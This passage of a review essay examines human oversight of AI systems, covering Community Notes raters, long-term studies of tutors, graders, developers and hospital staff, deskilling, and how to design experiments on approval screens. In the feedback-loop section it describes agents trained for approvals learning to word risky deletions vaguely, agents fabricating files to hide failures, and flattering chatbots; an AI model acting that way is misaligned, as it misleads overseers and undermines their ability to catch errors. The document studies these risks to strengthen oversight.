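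Later projects have kept the short votes. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combined public input with expert judgment to set rules for a language model. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied bridging methods, including the Community Notes formula, to agreement votes by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

### Participation without influence

Critics can fairly object that many voters may have very little power. In the 2022 version of Community Notes, raters counted in the final calculation only if at least 66% of certain early ratings they made matched the notes' provisional results. This and similar filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Someone could therefore rate notes conscientiously for weeks without affecting any of them. The filter also rewards raters for predicting the outcome, much as paying them to agree with the majority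 would.

Control over what people vote on has also become concentrated. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and argued that power had passed to a few hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Raters can reject these writers' notes, but they have nothing to approve on a post if nobody has written a note for it.

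X replies that people value the AI notes and still decide which ones appear. The broader argument for making participation easy is that few people would take part in anything harder. According to Indicator, only 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024, so a system that counted only writers' views would include far fewer people than one that also counts ratings. The bridging rule gives people with a minority viewpoint real power, because a note that only the larger side likes will usually fail.

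That power belongs to viewpoints more than to well-informed individuals. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has accounted for viewpoint, it gives all raters equal influence, whether or not they opened the sources.

Easy entry also helps organised groups, whose members can vote without understanding viewpoint factors. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful after it had passed. The note lost its passing status about a day later, though the subscribers may not have caused this.

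## Interviews and long-term observation of people who oversee AI

Click records can show that people approve faster or rate less often as time passes, but not why. They may be bored, or they may have learned that the AI is usually right. A laboratory session lasts about an hour, which is too short for people to tire of a task, form habits, lower their standards or lose a skill. Researchers who want to see these changes have to follow overseers for months. The few who have done so studied small groups and relied mainly on what participants told them.

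### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The course gave its 159 students a chatbot to help with weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, pick out undesirable chatbot behaviour and write feedback on how the chatbot should have behaved. At five each per week, the tutors would complete about 480 reviews in twelve weeks, compared with the students' 2,493 interactions with the chatbot.

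One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in workshops after 6 and 12 weeks. In week 9, the researchers responded to the first workshop with six changes, five to the screen and one to the chatbot itself:

| Change | What it did | What tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | More control; seven of the eight valued it |
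| Peer sharing | Let tutors show each other conversations, with a comment | A sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who could not reply | A more direct way to intervene, but little sense of connection |
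| New chatbot instructions | Used the tutors' feedback to make explanations shorter and hints less revealing | Welcome, but it happened only once |

### Whether the tutors wanted to go on

The tutors called the work boring, tedious and "like a chore". One eventually no longer wanted to read the conversations, and the task came up less and less in the weekly meetings. Yet most found the workload manageable. One said the problem was that the task took time "for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. A shorter screen would have saved them some effort, but they mainly doubted that the effort was worthwhile.

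The filter helped some tutors by letting them pick more interesting conversations, although all eight still found the work repetitive. It may also have made tutors less likely to find errors in dull conversations, because they could choose what interested them. Faas and colleagues did not test how many errors the tutors caught, so they can't say whether this happened.

The questionnaire answers don't always match the discussions. Tutors praised peer sharing, but all but one rated the task's ability to connect them with people the same or lower than before. The researchers suggest the feature made tutors notice what had been missing. That is possible, but with eight people the ratings could also have shifted by chance. Ratings of how tolerable the task was also fell slightly, perhaps because the tutors' own coursework piles up at the end of a semester.

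None of this measures participation directly. Reviewing was part of the job, so tutors had to continue even if they lost interest, and the paper doesn't report how many reviews they completed.

### What the tutors did not understand

In the first workshop, the tutors complained most about not knowing what their feedback achieved. The chatbot changed only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. Some tutors also wanted to know more about how the chatbot worked.

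The tutors could read every word of a conversation, but they still did not fully understand what the chatbot had done. Nobody had decided how it should behave, for instance how much help it should give. One tutor noticed that they had seen a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. A longer record would not have settled which behavior was right.

Before the changes, only one tutor's sense of mastery grew with practice. Afterwards, it grew for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. The mastery ratings reflect whether people feel they have clear goals and get feedback on their work, so they don't show that the tutors judged conversations better. In the second workshop, the tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered.

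Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't solve either of the main problems. An interface can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree and give them somewhere to discuss it, but the teaching team has to decide what the standard is. An interface also can't show tutors the effects of feedback that nobody uses.

In this case, the tutors seem to have become less willing to do the work because they didn't understand its consequences. A short report on what their feedback had changed would have given them more to read, but it might have improved both their understanding and their motivation. The study can't confirm this, because all six changes were introduced together, the tutors had only about three weeks with them, and no comparison group kept the old screen.

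### More information and fewer buttons

In earlier workshops, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people directly what they would want on such a screen. The researchers gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most still started regrading everything by hand, and found this inefficient and frustrating.

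The participants then looked for narrower goals. One checked answers that had received full marks. This seemed efficient, but it could only lower students' grades, and the participant felt bad about it. Another tried to keep students from failing because of an AI error, and enjoyed the work more. If graders generally follow what feels rewarding, they may catch harsh marking more often than lenient marking.

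When the four groups designed their own screens on paper, they mainly wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with colleagues and even with the AI. They added the AI's confidence in its marks, highlights on the passages that had decided a mark, and ways to sort the answers. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Another group added a "Board of Shame" for funny answers.

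Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons beside each answer, which had encouraged people to grade every answer, and kept only a button to finish the task. One of these groups also removed its progress bar.

People therefore don't always prefer less information, but they don't always prefer more either, since the reviewers of web-browsing agents ranked the full trace last. The graders wanted information that told them where to look and what their job was. The statistics tutors similarly wanted to hear more about the effects of their feedback, though one would have liked to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and write comments only where necessary.

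However, the features people ask for may not help them. The groups never used their paper designs to find errors, and 20 minutes of grading is too short to show whether anyone would still look at the confidence scores after a month. Some participants also wanted the AI to have a human-like name or appear as a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues caution that making the AI more companionable could bias the people who oversee it.

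### Developers who check the plan

Overseers can also simplify the task themselves, regardless of the interface. Several of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 judged an agent's work largely by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Many had worked hard on the plan with the agent, so they had some reason to rely on it. But this approach fails if the agent departs from the plan or if the plan rests on a mistake, as it does in the invoice example.

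The developers took other shortcuts. Some skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developers rarely watched agents at work, probably because they mostly assigned small tasks.

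But they did not take shortcuts on every task. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, not as laziness. Their interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, since people can't report errors they never noticed.

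The developers also described a problem that builds up over time. They understood the code less well because they had not written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed something, they had to review the code again in case the fix had changed something else.

### Standards and skills after months of use

The longest study of these effects took place in cancer treatment. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a hospital system that had introduced an AI to draft radiation plans. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched people work in 52 sessions. By the hospital's usual measures, the AI was a success, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

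The observers saw standards drift. One planner who used to draft three or four alternatives by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. No errors followed, and drafting fewer alternatives may be sensible when the AI is good. But a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting," and some staff felt they approved plans too quickly.

By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planners said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, it took them longer than it used to. The exercise was informal, and the paper gives no timings.

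One physicist blamed the new system's smoothness, saying that older, clunkier software "kept us thinking". The researchers then added details to the screen about who had made which decisions on earlier cases, when and why. Staff said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less likely to accept its plans automatically. This suggests that showing more information can slow the drift toward automatic acceptance, but the evidence is again self-reported, and there was no similar hospital without the added details for comparison.

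The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after they have used it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopy. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI, some in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so differences in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

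Neither medical study compared a simpler screen with a fuller one. In both studies, an AI took over part of the work, which may cause people to lose practice no matter how much the screen shows.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that training could reinforce the decline. Suppose an agent can describe the deletion of the invoices in two ways. "Remove unused files" is approved 97% of the time. "Remove 214 files; I searched only one folder for uses" is approved 70% of the time, because some developers stop to ask a question. If the company trains the agent to maximise approvals, the agent will learn to use the first version. Even if nobody intends it, later users will then see less of what they need, approve more easily, and supply more approvals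 of the same kind.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. The evidence for its steps varies:

| Step | Evidence from people who oversee agents | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| People check less closely | Developers' accounts of shortcuts and tiring approvals | Decades of research on automation |
| Their skills fade | Developers say they understand code less well when an agent writes it | Colonoscopy, radiation planning and essay writing |
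| Training rewards easy approval | No direct evidence | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them |
| Agents become harder to oversee as a result | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

The evidence therefore supports the first step fairly well, while the complete loop is a prediction. Agents sometimes hide failures, for instance by fabricating files, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no case of an agent learning to do this from careless approvals.

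They also answer three objections. One is that people might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The developers did adapt, though partly by finding easier substitutes for reading the code. Whether this supports or weakens the objection depends on how many errors the substitutes miss.

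Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but note that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong one. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. One of the hospital staff already made one plan by hand each week to stay in practice, and another ran a weekly bet on what the AI would propose, with a coffee as the prize. These ideas are inexpensive, but nobody in the study measured whether they preserved skill.

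Better-aligned AI might make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of tired overseers could make matters worse. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, so people's judgments may do less to correct AI. But this would also weaken the feedback loop they fear, because careless approvals can't directly affect an agent unless developers train on them.

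## How to test whether a simpler interface costs understanding

Laboratory studies of oversight screens usually keep all participants until the end, so they can't show how many would have given up. Product records show who gave up, but rarely what anyone understood. One experiment could measure both dropout and understanding if participants were free to leave and the experimenters counted those who did.

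### Assigning people before they see a screen

Suppose a company wants to compare a short approval prompt for its coding agent with a longer one. It invites 2,000 developers to review a batch of 40 requests, and randomly assigns each developer to one of the prompts before sending the invitations. The invitations are identical, so apart from chance, any difference in who starts, finishes or comes back next week is an effect of the prompt. If the company started the comparison later, for instance with people who had finished a training session on their prompt, it would miss those the prompt had already put off.

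The two prompts should differ in only one kind of simplification, or nobody will know which change mattered. A recent trial of consent forms shows the difficulty. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave 334 American adults one of three descriptions of the same stroke study, followed by 14 comprehension questions:

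| Form | Words | US school grade needed to read it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

People understood the medium form better than the long one. The medium form was shorter, but it also had tables, timelines and easier sentences, so the trial can't show which of these changes helped. The short form was about as easy to read as the medium one, so its score was probably ten points lower because of the missing content. Testing three levels of detail is more informative than testing two, because with only the long and short forms the researchers would have found no significant difference and concluded that length hardly matters.

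The company can also test two changes at once by showing a quarter of the developers both the list of files and a green tick, a quarter only the list, a quarter only the tick, and a quarter neither. Every developer then contributes to both comparisons.

Both groups review the same 40 requests in random order, including four seeded errors. The group using the shorter prompt is bound to do worse if the evidence for every error appears only on the longer one, but the shorter prompt will probably look harmless if the evidence always appears on both. The company should therefore include both kinds of error and report the results for each separately.

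### Asking what people understood

People sometimes reject a bad request for an irrelevant reason, so a catch rate is not a complete measure of understanding. The company should also ask people to predict what the system will do and what would change its result. For the deletion of the invoices, it could ask:

- **Action:** Which files will be gone after this command runs, and could the developer get them back?
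- **Mechanism:** If the agent had also searched the folder with the billing script, would it still have proposed the deletion?
- **Consequences:** If you answer "yes, and don't ask again", which later commands will run without a prompt?

Tests should score people's knowledge of how a procedure works separately from their understanding of what it means for their own choices, because people can learn the first without the second. In the prize-ranking experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, scores on practical questions about how to earn the most predicted how people ranked the prizes much better than scores on abstract questions did. A test for overseers should likewise focus on the decisions they have to make.

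The questions should come after the decision, because asking which files will disappear hints that developers should check the files. Even then, the questions teach developers what to look for in the next request. To see whether this raises the catch rate, the company could question some developers throughout the session and others only at the end, then compare the two groups. The prompt should stay visible during the questions, because overseers don't have to remember it at work. Emanuel and colleagues did not let people look back at the consent form, so the scores in that study partly reflect memory.

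After each decision, people can also state how confident they are that it was right. Confidence is part of what Dissanayake and colleagues call perceived oversight, not effective oversight, but it is still useful to record. A simplification that leaves people as confident in their wrong decisions as in their right ones has a drawback even if the catch rate stays the same.

### Better detection or more rejections

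A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at spotting them or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound items equally often has a d′ of 0. The criterion, *c*, measures reluctance to reject:

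*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Suppose the company's present screen has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and three possible replacements all raise the catch rate to 80%:

| Screen | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| C | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

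Only screen B helps people tell faulty items from sound ones. With screen A, they are as good at it as before but more inclined to reject items. With screen C, they are worse at it, which is easy to miss because they catch more of the faulty items.

In the experiment in which 80 volunteers used four approval screens, the same calculation, based on refusal rates, gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the screen organised around consequences. The fuller screen made people readier to refuse, but it also made them better at judging which actions to refuse. Nobody can do this calculation for Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, because the company published no false alarm rate.

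Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an interface can change people's readiness to say yes even when their accuracy looks the same. They had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was there. More knowledgeable participants had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different from other people's. If the company measured only accuracy, it could miss a change like this, which matters when wrongly approving a deletion does far more harm than wrongly refusing one.

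With only four seeded errors per person, many people will catch all or none of them, which makes d′ infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, avoid this by replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items behind the rate. Someone who catches all four errors then counts as catching 87.5%. This correction is rough, and with so few errors the company would do better to compare groups than to rank individuals.

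### When more people finish the simpler screen

The hardest problem is that people who finish a demanding task differ from those who give up. Take an invented case in which the company invites 1,000 people to each screen, and everyone who finishes has faced one seeded error:

| | Simple screen | Detailed screen |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished | 900 | 500 |
| Caught the error | 270 | 225 |
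| Catches per invitation | 27% | 22.5% |
| Catches per finisher | 30% | 45% |

Reviewers catch more errors per invitation with the simple screen. If each reviewer checks different items, the company will catch more errors overall by sending it out, at least before counting false alarms. This comparison is fair because a computer formed both groups of 1,000 at random.

People who finished with the simple screen scored 15 points lower on average, but this doesn't show that the screen reduced understanding, because the two groups of finishers aren't comparable. The simple screen kept 400 more people, who may have been less skilled or more hurried than the rest. They could have lowered the average even if the screen made nobody worse.

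If everyone who finishes the detailed version would also finish the simple one, the 900 people who finished the simple screen include about 500 persistent people, like those who finished the detailed version, and 400 whom the detailed version would have put off. The company can't tell the two groups apart, so the persistent people's catch rate on the simple screen could be anywhere from 0%, if the other 400 made all 270 catches, to 54%, if the other 400 made none.

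So the persistent people's catch rate on the simple screen could be anywhere from 0% to 54%, compared with 45% on the detailed one. The simple screen may have lowered their catch rate by up to 45 points or raised it by up to 9. The 15-point gap therefore does not establish a loss of understanding. A larger experiment with the same dropout would not resolve this, because the range does not come from sampling error.

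**Baseline tests** can narrow the range. Before assigning anyone to a screen, the company gives everyone the same short test of ability. Ability can make a large difference: in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Suppose half of the people invited to each screen score high on the company's test and half score low, with these results:

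| | Simple: finished | Simple: caught | Detailed: finished | Detailed: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 450 | 200 (44%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Low scorers | 450 | 70 (16%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the company can now calculate separate ranges for high and low scorers. Only 50 of the high scorers who finished the simple screen would have given up on the detailed one, so the 400 persistent high scorers made at least 150 of the 200 catches. The range for all 500 persistent people shrinks to 30–54%. If people who stay are otherwise like people with the same score who leave, the best estimate is 39%, and the gap is 6 points instead of 15. That assumption may be wrong, since patience probably matters as well as skill.

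**Paying people to finish** addresses the problem directly. Suppose that with payment, 920 people finish the simple screen and 880 finish the detailed one, and the simple screen's catch rate is still 30%. The catch rate of the 880 persistent people on the simple screen would then be between 27% and 31%. A 40% catch rate on the detailed screen would be good evidence of a real loss of understanding.

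An experiment that pays everyone to stay can't measure how many would have stayed without payment. The company could offer payment to a random half of each group, then measure participation in the unpaid half and understanding in the paid half. The payment should depend on finishing, not on accuracy, because a bonus for accuracy would change how hard people look. Some people will still click through to the end for the money, so the paid group may do worse than willing volunteers would.

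**In a crossover design**, everyone uses both screens, with different requests on each, and half the people start with the simple one. The company compares each person's results on the two screens, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But people carry over what they learn. Someone who starts with the detailed screen may discover that agents often search only one folder, and remember to ask about this when the short prompt leaves it out. The simple screen would then look better than it is. The company can check for this by comparing only the results from the screen each person used first. People who give up halfway through drop out of the comparison, so crossover designs work best with people who have to finish, such as staff whose job is reviewing.

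### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the catch rate on the detailed screen is 40%, and the company wants to know if the simple screen lowers it to 30%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it does exist. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

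The 1.96 and 0.84 are the z values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so about 355 people per group is a reasonable target. To detect a fall of only five points, from 40% to 35%, the company would need nearly 1,500 per group. These figures count only people who finish, so if half drop out, the company has to invite twice as many. Most laboratory studies of oversight screens are far smaller than this.

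The calculation assumes one seeded error per person. Using more errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the others. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, ten errors are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and around 100 people per group would be enough. The ten errors should also be of different kinds, so that the company learns about more than one kind of mistake.

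### Showing that little was lost

A company that wants to show that its simpler screen is acceptable needs a non-inferiority test. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small enough experiment will almost never detect one. In a non-inferiority test, the company decides in advance how large a loss of understanding it would tolerate, called the margin. It accepts the simpler screen only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes losses as large as the margin or larger.

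*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) reports a large test of this kind. It was part of START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 77 clinics to a standard consent form of 5,927 words and 77 to a concise one of 1,821 words. They assigned whole clinics so that staff would not have to use two forms. A company whose reviewers discuss their work with each other might also assign whole teams, although it would then need more people.

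The main question was how the researchers would decide who got treatment early, and the correct answer was by "a random method like flipping a coin". With the concise form, 80.2% of people answered correctly, compared with 82.0% with the standard form. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form was 0.75 percentage points ahead, with an interval from 3.7 points behind to 5.2 points ahead. The concise form passed because even the low end of that interval was within the allowed loss of 7.5 points. The median score on all 16 comprehension questions was 13 with both forms.

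If the interval had run from 9 points behind to 3 ahead, the difference would still not have been statistically significant, but the concise form would have failed. The trial could rule out a large loss because it had 4,229 usable responses.

Dropout was a small problem even here. At clinics with the standard form, 6.1% of people did not complete the survey, compared with 2.6% at clinics with the concise form. Even if everyone missing from the standard group had answered correctly and everyone missing from the concise group incorrectly, the concise form would have been 4.9 points behind before any adjustment. That is within the margin, although the true gap could exceed it because of chance variation.

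The trial has two other limits as a model for oversight. The researchers surveyed only people who had already agreed to join START, so they can't say whether the shorter form persuaded more people to join. Staff also talked people through the study, which may have made up for anything the form left out. At 48% of the clinics, these discussions usually lasted an hour or more, whereas a developer facing an approval prompt has no such help. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their forms online without staff, but their participants were only imagining that they might join a study.

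For an approval screen, the margin should depend on how much harm a missed error does. If the true catch rate is 40% with both screens, a margin of 10 points requires about 375 people per group, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,500. The company also needs a margin for false alarms, because otherwise a screen could pass the test even if people using it rejected everything.

A company might set a generous margin because the simpler screen attracts more reviewers. In the invented case, 900 finishers would need a catch rate of only 25% to match the 225 catches from the detailed screen. Comparing total catches is a sensible way to decide which screen to use, but people could still understand less than before with a simpler screen that passes at a catch rate of 26%.

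### Planting errors in everyday work

An experiment lasts days or weeks, and people may behave differently after a year. Airports keep measuring their screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose catch rate on these images falls below a minimum, and those screeners have to pass another test before they return to work.

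In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images. By these ratings, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful, since about two thirds of the images looked realistic.

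Companies that collect preference labels plant "golden questions", comparisons with a known answer, among the others. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answer must be nearly certain and that the question must look like all the others. To find candidates, they use a reward model and keep the pairs of responses for which its predictions are most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. In an experiment with 90 raters, passing or failing the golden questions predicted raters' accuracy on the rest of the work better than passing or failing obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

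However, this method is biased toward the pairs that are easiest for a model. Those are probably easy for people too, so a rater can pass while missing every subtle error. And if the reward model scores long answers higher, some of the golden questions may reward raters for choosing the longer answer. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts check the model's selection, which should help with the length bias but not much with the lack of subtle errors.

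Raters may also adjust to the checks. If a bonus depends on passing, and more golden questions make the test more precise, a diligent rater becomes almost certain to pass and can work a little less hard. In Liu and colleagues' model, raters reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark, so additional questions improve the test much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict.

When a comparison has no correct answer, repeated pairs can replace golden questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for preference labels and models a rater who sometimes judges carefully and sometimes picks at random. A rater who picks at random 20% of the time and otherwise never changes their mind would give the same answer on 82% of repeated pairs and get 90% of golden questions right.

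Companies could also plant errors in the work of AI agents, but people see very little of that work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figures on how much people review. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and, after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them with the help of AI summaries.

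Planting the flaw directly among those 50 would test the reviewers and their summaries. To also test whether the flaw reaches a person at all, which may be the step more likely to fail, it would have to be planted in the agents' original work.

### Rare errors, suspicious reviewers and long sessions

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found that rare targets make people much more reluctant to report one, but do not reliably change how well people distinguish targets from non-targets (d′). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

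This suggests how to interpret an experiment in which half of the requests are faulty. Suppose reviewers in the experiment have a d′ of 2, catching 84% of errors and wrongly rejecting 16% of sound requests. If reviewers at work distinguish requests equally well but are more reluctant to reject them, with *c* rising from 0 to 1, they will catch 50% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of sound requests. The d′ from the experiment may carry over to everyday work, but the catch rate won't. Reading a command is quite different from searching an image, so the company should test at least two error rates to check whether d′ stays the same.

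Seeding errors at a realistic rate requires many requests. If one request in 1,000 contains a seeded error, the company needs 355,000 requests per screen to give reviewers 355 chances to catch one. At one in 50, it needs about 18,000, but reviewers will come to expect errors more often than they should.

Planting errors can also change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters, and the researchers added extra trials with a known target, followed by feedback. The extra trials helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. But when all the extra trials contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter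 the researchers had planted most often.

If reviewers of AI behave similarly, a company that plants only dangerous deletions will see its catch rate for deletions rise while reviewers remain just as likely to miss a leaked password. The company can hold back some kinds of error until late in the study to measure how well reviewers catch errors they have not learned to expect. It should also base the planted errors on real incidents, including dull ones, instead of inventing whatever is easiest to plant.

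A company also cannot count on planted errors to improve review. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier attempt with bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

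Reviewers may also work out that they are being tested. Keeping the tests secret would be hard and could destroy trust once somebody noticed. The company can tell reviewers that some requests are tests without revealing which, and make sure that no planted command can ever run. It can check whether the tests are recognisable by asking a separate group to pick them out. If this group can do so from the wording alone, without working out what the command does, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers do on real requests.

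Finally, the company should let sessions run as long as they do at work and place the errors at random points. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of tiredness from differences between early and late requests. People who reach the 200th request are also unlikely to be typical, so the company should compare their late decisions with their own early ones, not with those of people who stopped sooner. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires, and in that model safety is greatest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. The best number to send may well depend on the screen. A detailed prompt could work better than a simple one over the first ten requests and worse over the next hundred, so a company that ended its experiment at ten would choose the wrong prompt.
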